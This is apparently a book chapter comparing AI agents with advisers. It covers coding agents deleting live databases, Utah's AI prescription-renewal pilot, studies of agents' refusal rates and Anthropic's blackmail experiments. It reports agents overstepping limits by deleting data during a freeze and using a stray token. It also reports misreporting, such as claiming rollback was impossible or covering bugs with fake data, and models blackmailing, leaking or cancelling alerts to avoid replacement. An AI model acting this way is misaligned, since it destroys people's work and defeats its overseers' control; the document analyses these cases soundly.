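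The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are now running their own simulation, in which they observe language-model agents managing portfolios in an artificial market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall has also raised the possibility that trading agents could collude.

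Breeden suggested that markets might need new guardrails for agents, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading across the market. A halt would give people time to find and correct a false report. If they reopened the market without correcting the report, the agents could make the same trades again.

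## Coding agents that deleted company databases

A cap on exposure would have stopped Knight Capital's program, but it is little use against an agent that can delete a company's database with one command. In 2025 and 2026, several small companies lost live data to coding agents, which write software and run the commands that test and publish it. Some of the people affected published accounts that help separate the model's mistakes from the access people had given it.

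### Replit and the eleven warnings

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* follows the project day by day. On 17 July, the project's eighth day, Lemkin complained publicly that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. By the next day it had deleted the app's live database.

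Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, then deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could do this because Replit used the app's only database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr accepts some of the blame, since no one there had considered that testing and live data might share a database.

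Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project was nine days old. This confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model asked to explain its own behaviour produces a plausible explanation, which may not be the true one. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called the deletion unacceptable.

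The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so nobody could restore the data. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginners' guide had already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to NDTV, Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right documentation, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

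### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database with a single request, which took nine seconds. The company's founder described the loss the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its side soon afterwards (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

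1. The agent, a program called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test copy of the system.
2. It ran into a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for a token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had stored it for managing web addresses.
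4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request. The token was valid for the whole account, so Railway's system deleted the volume at once.
5. The volume held the live data and its backups, so PocketOS lost access to both.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

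Railway eventually recovered everything. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full power, because users can limit a token to a single project, but he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens steered people towards more access than they needed. The narrower tokens he describes restrict where a program can act, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do, for example by letting it manage web addresses but never delete a volume.

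A third case involved Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and runs DataTalks.Club, a learning community with more than 100,000 members. He wanted a second website to share the infrastructure of his course platform. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but he went ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that a set-up mistake on a new laptop then left the automation unable to distinguish real parts from duplicates it could safely delete. The agent ran a Terraform command that erased the live platform, including two and a half years of records and their snapshots.

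Grigorev got the database back, but had one lasting cost, which he gives in the title of his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He had overruled the system when its advice was right, but it was wrong when it acted as an agent.

### Four causes of the losses

| Cause | Replit | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mistake | Deleted data during a freeze | Guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy | Deleted the live platform along with the duplicates, after a human set-up error |
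| Excessive permissions | Direct access to the only database | A token for the whole account, within the agent's reach | Power to delete the live platform |
| Missing approval step | Lemkin's instruction to ask first, with nothing to enforce it | No confirmation before deletion | Agent ran the deletion command itself |
| Inadequate backups | Backups worked, but the agent denied it | Customer's backups in the same volume; off-site copies only Railway could reach | Snapshots deleted with the database |

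Crane blames Cursor and Railway, including the way Railway stored backups, and he has a good case on each point. But PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev takes responsibility for his own incident.

A permanent loss requires all four safeguards to fail. Let *m* be the chance that the model attempts a wrongful deletion during a task, *a* the chance that its permissions allow it, *c* the catch rate of the approval step, and *b* the chance that the backups fail. The chance of permanent loss in any one task is then

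*m* × *a* × (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year, and the model attempts a wrongful deletion in one task in 10,000. The model's permissions always allow the deletion, nobody reviews the model's actions, and backups fail one time in ten. The company should expect ten deletions a year, one of them permanent. The next table shows what happens if the company improves only one safeguard. The figures are invented, except for the 34% catch rate, which comes from the doctors who used CORA.

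| Improvement | Deletions per year | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Model makes half as many mistakes | 5 | 0.5 |
| A person approves each deletion and catches 34% of the wrong ones | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| Backups fail one time in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Permissions block 99% of wrongful deletions | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Better backups make permanent data loss much less likely, but they don't prevent the deletions. PocketOS recovered all its data, but its customers still had serious problems that Saturday.

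The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the action that deleted the data also deleted the ordinary backups, so *b* was close to 1 when the data was lost. A backup protects against this only if the agent's account cannot reach it. All three companies got their data back, but others may not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

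### Why "do not change anything" did not prevent changes

An instruction to an agent is text that the harness gives the model along with code, error messages and the earlier conversation, all of which influence what the model writes next. The instruction "Do not change anything" makes a deletion command less likely, but if the model writes one anyway, a harness with no check of its own will run it.

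The database checks the permissions of the agent's account when a command reaches it. If the account has read-only access, the database rejects the deletion, regardless of what the conversation contains. Lemkin's eleven warnings added text to the conversation but did not change the account's permissions. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design had made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

Even a model that almost always follows instructions is not reliable enough for a long project. If it breaks an instruction in one action out of 1,000, it will more likely than not have broken it within 693 actions, by the same calculation used earlier for uncaught errors.

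An agent also has to interpret its instructions. PocketOS's agent was working under a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is the program that developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so on a literal reading the rule arguably did not apply. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that the deletion violated the rule, but the data was already gone. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

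The same distinction applies on the heparin ward. A hospital can tell its agent never to exceed 2,000 units per hour, or it can set the pump to block any higher rate. The pump's limit holds even if the agent misreads the instruction or never receives it.

Permissions protect data only if the agent cannot find another way in, and PocketOS's agent found a second token. Permissions also cannot allow only good edits, so an agent allowed to edit an app's code can still edit it badly. According to Rootly, Grigorev nevertheless thinks that boundaries on access matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. That seems right, because a list of forbidden commands would have to include every way of deleting something. But boundaries can also fail. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, while working on a test it had set them, had left the environment meant to contain them and entered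 another company's systems (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*).

### Whether a chatbot would have caused the same losses

Suppose that each company had used a chatbot that gave the same wrong advice but could not run any commands.

If the agent at PocketOS had only given advice, somebody would have had to delete the volume by hand. The obvious place to do so was Railway's dashboard, which already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours. The agent instead used Railway's interface for programs, which had no such undo period. Even an employee who followed the advice without thinking would therefore probably have been able to get the data back.

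Lemkin would not have needed technical knowledge to reject the chatbot's advice during the freeze, because he had already ruled out all changes. Without the freeze, he might well have agreed to clear what he took to be a test database.

Grigorev's case is harder to judge. When someone runs Terraform by hand, it normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". An expert might have spotted the course platform on that list, but Grigorev had made the set-up mistake himself and might have typed "yes" believing that everything on it was a duplicate.

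Using a chatbot instead of an agent would probably have prevented at least the PocketOS loss and the Replit deletion. But a chatbot could have done just as much damage afterwards with bad advice. When Replit's agent told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, it was acting as an adviser, and he could have lost everything by believing it. He caught the error because he could easily test the claim by trying to restore the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time.

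### What the suppliers changed

Replit, Railway and Cursor now offer more protection than Lemkin had in July 2025, but users get only some of it automatically.

| Protection | Supplier | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases, with the agent unable to change the live one | Replit | Yes, for new apps |
| Automatic snapshots of a project | Replit | Yes, but restoring a database takes an extra step |
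| 48-hour delay before deletion, including for requests from programs | Railway | Yes |
| Tokens limited to one project | Railway | No |
| Planning before any changes | Replit and Cursor | No |

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit released the separate databases as a test version within days of the deletion. On 5 December, Replit (2025) made its new database system the default for new apps. It automatically creates a separate live database when a user publishes an app with data in it. The agent can read a copy of the live data but cannot modify the original, according to Replit's current documentation, and this restriction would have saved Lemkin's records.

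The agent can still cause live data to be deleted indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, Replit makes the same change to the live one when the user next publishes the app. A permission that blocked this would also block legitimate updates, so Replit instead flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. A user who doesn't understand the warning could still approve the deletion.

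Restoring a database is more complicated than pressing a single button. The guide that The Stack quoted in 2025 described a rollback that included database changes. According to Replit, a rollback now doesn't change the test database unless the user selects an extra option, and the live database needs a separate procedure. Keeping them separate makes sense because restoring last week's live database would also erase this week's orders, but someone who has just lost data has to know which procedure to use. On 1 August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to its documentation, which should make the agent's advice about recovery more accurate.

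In the week of the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Its optional Guardrails controls let a company's administrators forbid certain actions, but the two current policies cover public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Railway also offers a connector that gives agents short-lived access to projects the user has chosen and a fixed list of functions. An agent using it can still pick the wrong function, so Abdelwahab's claim that such an agent can't "go rogue" is too strong.

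Planning modes go further by returning the agent to an adviser's role. Replit (2025) introduced one on 5 September. Tessl reported that the agent could not change code in this mode. It started work only after the user had reviewed its list of tasks and clicked "Start building". The default remained the mode that makes changes, according to Replit's *Plan Mode*. Cursor has a similar mode that the user must switch on (Cursor's *Plan mode*). Such a mode works only if the software enforces it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite instructions to stop, and a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode was enforced.

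Replit's newer documentation describes planning "without a separate mode". The user asks for a plan in ordinary language, and Replit recommends telling the agent explicitly if it should not go on to build it. Preventing the agent from building during planning now seems to depend on an instruction again, rather than a technical restriction. Someone who declared a freeze like Lemkin's today could rely on a permission to protect the live data, but would apparently have to trust the agent to leave the code alone.

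## Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions

The coding agents could delete live data as soon as they were deployed. Utah is taking a more gradual approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Doctors first check every renewal before it goes out, then check renewals afterwards, and eventually check only a sample.

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Seven months in, a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fortune (2026) had reported two days after the announcement that AI was prescribing medication with "no doctor required", but that describes the pilot's intended final stage. For those seven months the AI had been an adviser, so the results published so far are evidence about AI in that role.

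Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state rules for an individual company for up to 12 months at a time. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

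### One renewal, from pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a patient is about to run out of apixaban, a blood thinner that comes as a pill. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, whereas a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39. Under the agreement, the renewal goes like this:

1. The patient opens a free account, acknowledges a notice that the service uses AI, and proves their identity through an outside company.
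2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
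5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a Utah-licensed doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. In the first phase a doctor reviews each approval. In later phases the approval goes straight to the pharmacy.
7. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal, and can dispense the drug or raise a concern with Doctronic's doctors.

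Documents support the first three steps, but step 4 depends largely on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a full health record may contain information that a pharmacy record can miss: recent kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, or a note that another doctor has stopped the drug.

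### What each limit does to an error

| Limit | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| About 190 permitted drugs; no controlled substances or injectables | Less harm, because many of the most dangerous drugs are off the list |
| No new drugs or changes of dose | Fewer errors, because a clinician has already chosen the treatment |
| 30 to 90 days per renewal, and a limited number before a visit | Less harm, because a wrong renewal runs out |
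| Doctor's review before issue (phase 1) | Fewer errors, if the doctor notices them |
| Doctor's review after issue (phase 2) | Easier to reverse, because the patient can stop after a few doses |
| Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals (phase 3) | Little protection for one patient, but can reveal repeated faults |
| Monthly reports, and the state's right to end the pilot at any time | Fewer patients affected by a fault that someone has found |
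| Insurance and a named doctor | No direct effect, but money for injured patients and a reason for the company to be careful |

Phase 1 originally covered the first 250 patients and phase 2 the next 1,000. The state has since tightened the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own. Under the old rule, the first 250 might have been nearly all for blood pressure pills, and the software could then have started renewing blood thinners on its own. The new rule is safer but slower. If blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, Doctronic will need about 12,500 renewals to reach 250 of them.

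Phase 2 is less settled. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare's account has the company checking only 10%.

Sampling is much worse than full review at finding rare faults. Suppose that ten of 10,000 renewals in a month are harmful. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 5% sample has a 40% chance. The doctor still has to recognise the error, and by then the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

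The rules on liability were weak at first. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. The office now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

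Each prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office says puts an accountable practitioner behind every order. But under the agreement, the state licensing division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI handled, though an injured patient can still sue.

### What agreement with doctors can show

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study that both of its founders co-wrote. It compared the AI's conclusions with those of the treating doctors in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the AI's better in 36.1% of those cases.

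These results are good, but they come from a different task than renewing prescriptions. A patient with a sore throat has a new problem to describe, whereas the danger in a renewal is a change that the patient hasn't noticed or doesn't think relevant. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

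High agreement with doctors is also easy to achieve when they approve most requests. If doctors would approve 95% of requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time but miss every patient who should have stopped the drug.

A few hundred cases also cannot rule out rare harms. The table shows the earlier calculation for uncaught errors applied to the agreement's original thresholds, under the generous assumption that reviewers recognise every harmful renewal.

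| True rate of harmful renewals | Chance of seeing none in 250 | Chance of seeing none in 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

A first phase with no harmful renewals would therefore be good evidence that fewer than one renewal in 100 is harmful. It would be very weak evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, which would still mean 100 harmful renewals a year if Doctronic handled 100,000.

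The doctor and the AI can also agree and both be wrong, because the doctor relies on the information the AI has gathered. If the patient on apixaban never mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, neither has a reason to object. Reviewers can also miss visible errors, as happened in the trials of doctors receiving AI advice.

### Results since the launch

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

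The state published five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The reviewing doctor accepted about 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
- The AI referred 280 requests to a doctor, who thought about 193 of the referrals appropriate and 87 overcautious.

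A second doctor reviewed the 65 questioned renewals and was satisfied with most of them, but neither doctor would approve about 22 without more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one doctor accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations. That figure is generous because no second doctor checked the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The state has started an independent review.

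The overcautious referrals are reassuring about safety, but Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 91% agreement rate would then describe an older version. The agreement provides for regular updates but does not require a return to phase 1 after each one. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

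### Missed doses and missed changes

One argument for the pilot is that patients run out of medicine while waiting for a renewal. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who finishes their blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Failure to take prescribed medicine is linked to an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them.

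The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics imply. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, using only the pharmacy's record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that changes over time matter most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record or take a free video visit, but not require either, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

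Doctors object that a renewal is a medical decision. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned about the pilot only after the system went live. It wrote that each refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their condition or history has often changed. He gave the example of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer.

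The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer for that month's patients, but not for the later phases, which worried the board most.

The state afterwards set up a working group with the board and removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches, from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding and recent procedures, a first renewal of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and then a review twice a year with current laboratory results. Such close supervision would make a patient on apixaban much safer, but the AI would then mostly save paperwork between visits.

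The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full health record matters most. But its own memorandum weakens that claim, because it mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins among the laboratory results a full record can supply, and Doctronic can renew both drugs.

Nobody yet has the numbers needed to compare the two risks. Suppose 10,000 AI renewals spare 500 patients a gap in treatment, and one in 500 such gaps would have caused a stroke or heart attack. The AI would then prevent one serious harm, so to improve safety overall it would have to cause fewer than one serious harm per 10,000 renewals. Even if it caused harm at exactly that rate, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none among the first 1,250 patients. One fewer stroke would not be noticeable in that group either. Three months into the trial, the state had no robust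 evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal law, and the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for authorisation. The FDA's exemption for advice that a professional can check looks hard to apply once no professional checks a renewal before it goes out.

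### From renewals to new prescriptions

The agreement was due to end in October 2026. The state can extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time, but says in its published answers that it has yet to decide on any extension. It has approved other pilots, including one by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

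Utah has gone furthest beyond renewals in a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages: a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, conducts daily reviews of those for the next 500 after the AI has issued them, and then reviews a weekly sample. The state describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. If there is a severe adverse event, a doctor must again review every prescription.

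Treating acne requires a new diagnosis, unlike renewing a prescription, but the task is still narrow. The AI chooses among approved creams and gels for adults without severe acne, and the usual harm from a bad choice is irritated skin. Staged release suits this work, as it suits simple renewals, because the next case resembles the last few hundred, a doctor can judge each one, and most mistakes do limited damage before someone stops them.

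Much of what agents do is less uniform than renewing prescriptions. PocketOS could have approved hundreds of its coding agent's edits without learning whether the agent would delete a storage volume when it had a login problem. Intelligence analysts don't have 250 similar Chinese ships on which to test a chatbot.

Utah's rule on medicine groups suggests a partial solution, to stop requiring approval for one kind of action at a time. A hospital could let its heparin agent make small rate changes on its own once doctors had reviewed several hundred of them, and still require approval for large ones. A software company could do the same with edits to test code while its permissions still blocked deletions. But each new kind of action needs its own batch of reviewed cases, which will take longest to collect for rare, dangerous actions.

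## Experiments that let language models act

Utah is testing its prescribing AI on real patients, so it has to keep dangerous cases rare. Researchers using simulations can create as many dangerous cases as they like, because the bank, the company or the army exists only in software. This lets them test whether a language model makes worse choices when it can act than when it only answers. If it does, an agent is riskier than an adviser both because nobody checks its actions and because more of them are bad.

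### Harmful requests in chat and in action

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and have mostly tested that training on text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. People had reworded the requests given to the agent, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

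Later studies found more mixed results. In *SafeArena* (2025), a web agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful tasks, while one running Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 matched pairs of requests. When requests were framed as operations for an agent, refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b and from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, but only from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

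The power to act may not be the only cause. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), refusal rates fell on four sets of test questions once the models could look up outside information, which an adviser might also do. The surrounding software matters too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded 70 percentage points more often with one research agent, DrugAgent, than with the same model alone. The agent was also worse at legitimate work, with accuracy on a science test 34 points lower than the model's own.

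In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open models matched versions of them. In one version the model could only chat, while in another it had connectors for tasks such as sending a wire transfer or retrieving a patient's record. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether a connector call was unsafe, for example because it lacked the required authorisation. Each model received 384 harmful requests in each version.

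| Model | Requests not refused in chat | Requests leading to an unsafe call as an agent | Share of chat refusals where the agent version made an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The last column gives the researchers' main result, which shows that refusing a request in chat does not guarantee safe action. But it counts only changes for the worse, leaving out requests that a model answered in chat and then handled without an unsafe call as an agent. The published rates imply that Qwen did worse as an agent on about 150 requests and better on about 36, while Gemma did worse on about 32 and better on about 107. By this count, three of the five models were safer as agents than in chat.

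That is probably too favorable to them. Command R called a connector for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. But it called one for only 40% of harmless requests, so it looked safe largely because it made so few calls. Also, a chatbot that doesn't refuse a harmful request hasn't necessarily helped anyone do harm. In the study of science agents, GPT-6-Luna on its own explicitly refused only 46.0% of harmful requests, yet only 2.7% of harmful requests succeeded.

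*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only a lack of the necessary connectors. A chatbot asked to make a fraudulent payment might decline only because it has no way to pay anyone. Adding a payment connector removes that reason, so the chatbot's refusal rate can fall even if its tendency to refuse fraud as harmful has not weakened.

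Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. In four of the five models, a pattern associated with refusal was weaker when the model had connectors. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, and mostly by stopping the model from making any calls. The weaker pattern therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

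Cartagena and Teixeira tested six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that an agent can refuse and act in the same run. With instructions that encouraged it to use its connectors, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude, the share of refusals with a forbidden call was 7%. Some of these agents may have opened confidential records, recognised the problem and declined to pass the contents on. That would still break the rule, but it would cause less harm than sharing the records.

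A safety instruction to check that each action was authorised raised GPT-5.2's share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Software that blocked forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often the six models attempted them, but it reduced leaks of personal information in every model. Many of the requests were designed to defeat safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

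### How a harmless objective can lead to harm

An agent can also cause harm when nobody asks it to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), uses "specification gaming" to mean taking shortcuts or exploiting loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. One example, quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

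Suppose a hospital gives an agent control of the server that holds its patient records. The objective is to keep the server running for as much of each month as possible. One security update a month requires a ten-minute restart, and a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. The agent has three options:

1. It can install the update and restart, which gives an uptime of 99.977%.
2. It can block the update, which gives 100%.
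3. It can run the records on a second server during the restart, which also gives 100%, but only if the hospital has bought one.

Without a second server, blocking the update gets the best score. But if a missing update adds a 1% chance each month of an attack that shuts the server down for three days, the expected downtime from attacks is 43 minutes a month. That is more than four times the downtime from the restart, so blocking the update is a bad choice even by the agent's own measure. Yet in 99 months out of 100, there will be no downtime from such an attack. If attackers copy the records without shutting the server down, the damage will never appear in the uptime figure.

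Software that only gave advice could recommend the same thing, but an administrator would probably recognise "turn off security updates" as a bad idea. The hospital could remove the agent's incentive by counting only unplanned outages. It could also deny the agent permission to change the update settings, so the agent could not turn off updates even if its objective had another flaw.

### Blackmail at a simulated company

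The uptime agent does harm because its objective leaves out security. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested whether agents would act against the company that deployed them when it planned to replace them or when its new direction conflicted with their goal. Language models played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model had the following information:

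1. Its instructions said that its primary goal was to serve American interests.
2. Emails showed the company moving towards a global strategy instead.
3. An executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a model that supported the new strategy.
4. Kyle was having an affair and wanted to keep it secret.
5. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody who could overrule him was reachable.

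Nobody told the models to threaten Kyle, and some wrote in their reasoning that doing so was unethical before they did it. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each of 16 models, then ran a version without the goal conflict, in which Kyle was replacing Alex with a better model that had the same priorities. To test a goal conflict without the threat of replacement, they used a different scenario in which a supposed rival company asked the agent for confidential documents. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

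| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked documents: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, once in 100 runs, so the behaviour was not random. The triggers differed between models. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone over the threat alone, whereas Claude Opus 4 usually did. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the story in the emails.

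Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaks from 96% to 75%. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room with lethal conditions, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Nine of the ten models in the published results cancelled it at least some of the time.

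The 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often an email agent would blackmail someone in a real office, because the scenarios were contrived. The researchers repeatedly rewrote them to make two Claude models misbehave, and made blackmail look like the only option that would work. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may also respond to a secret affair and a deadline as if they were the plot of a thriller.

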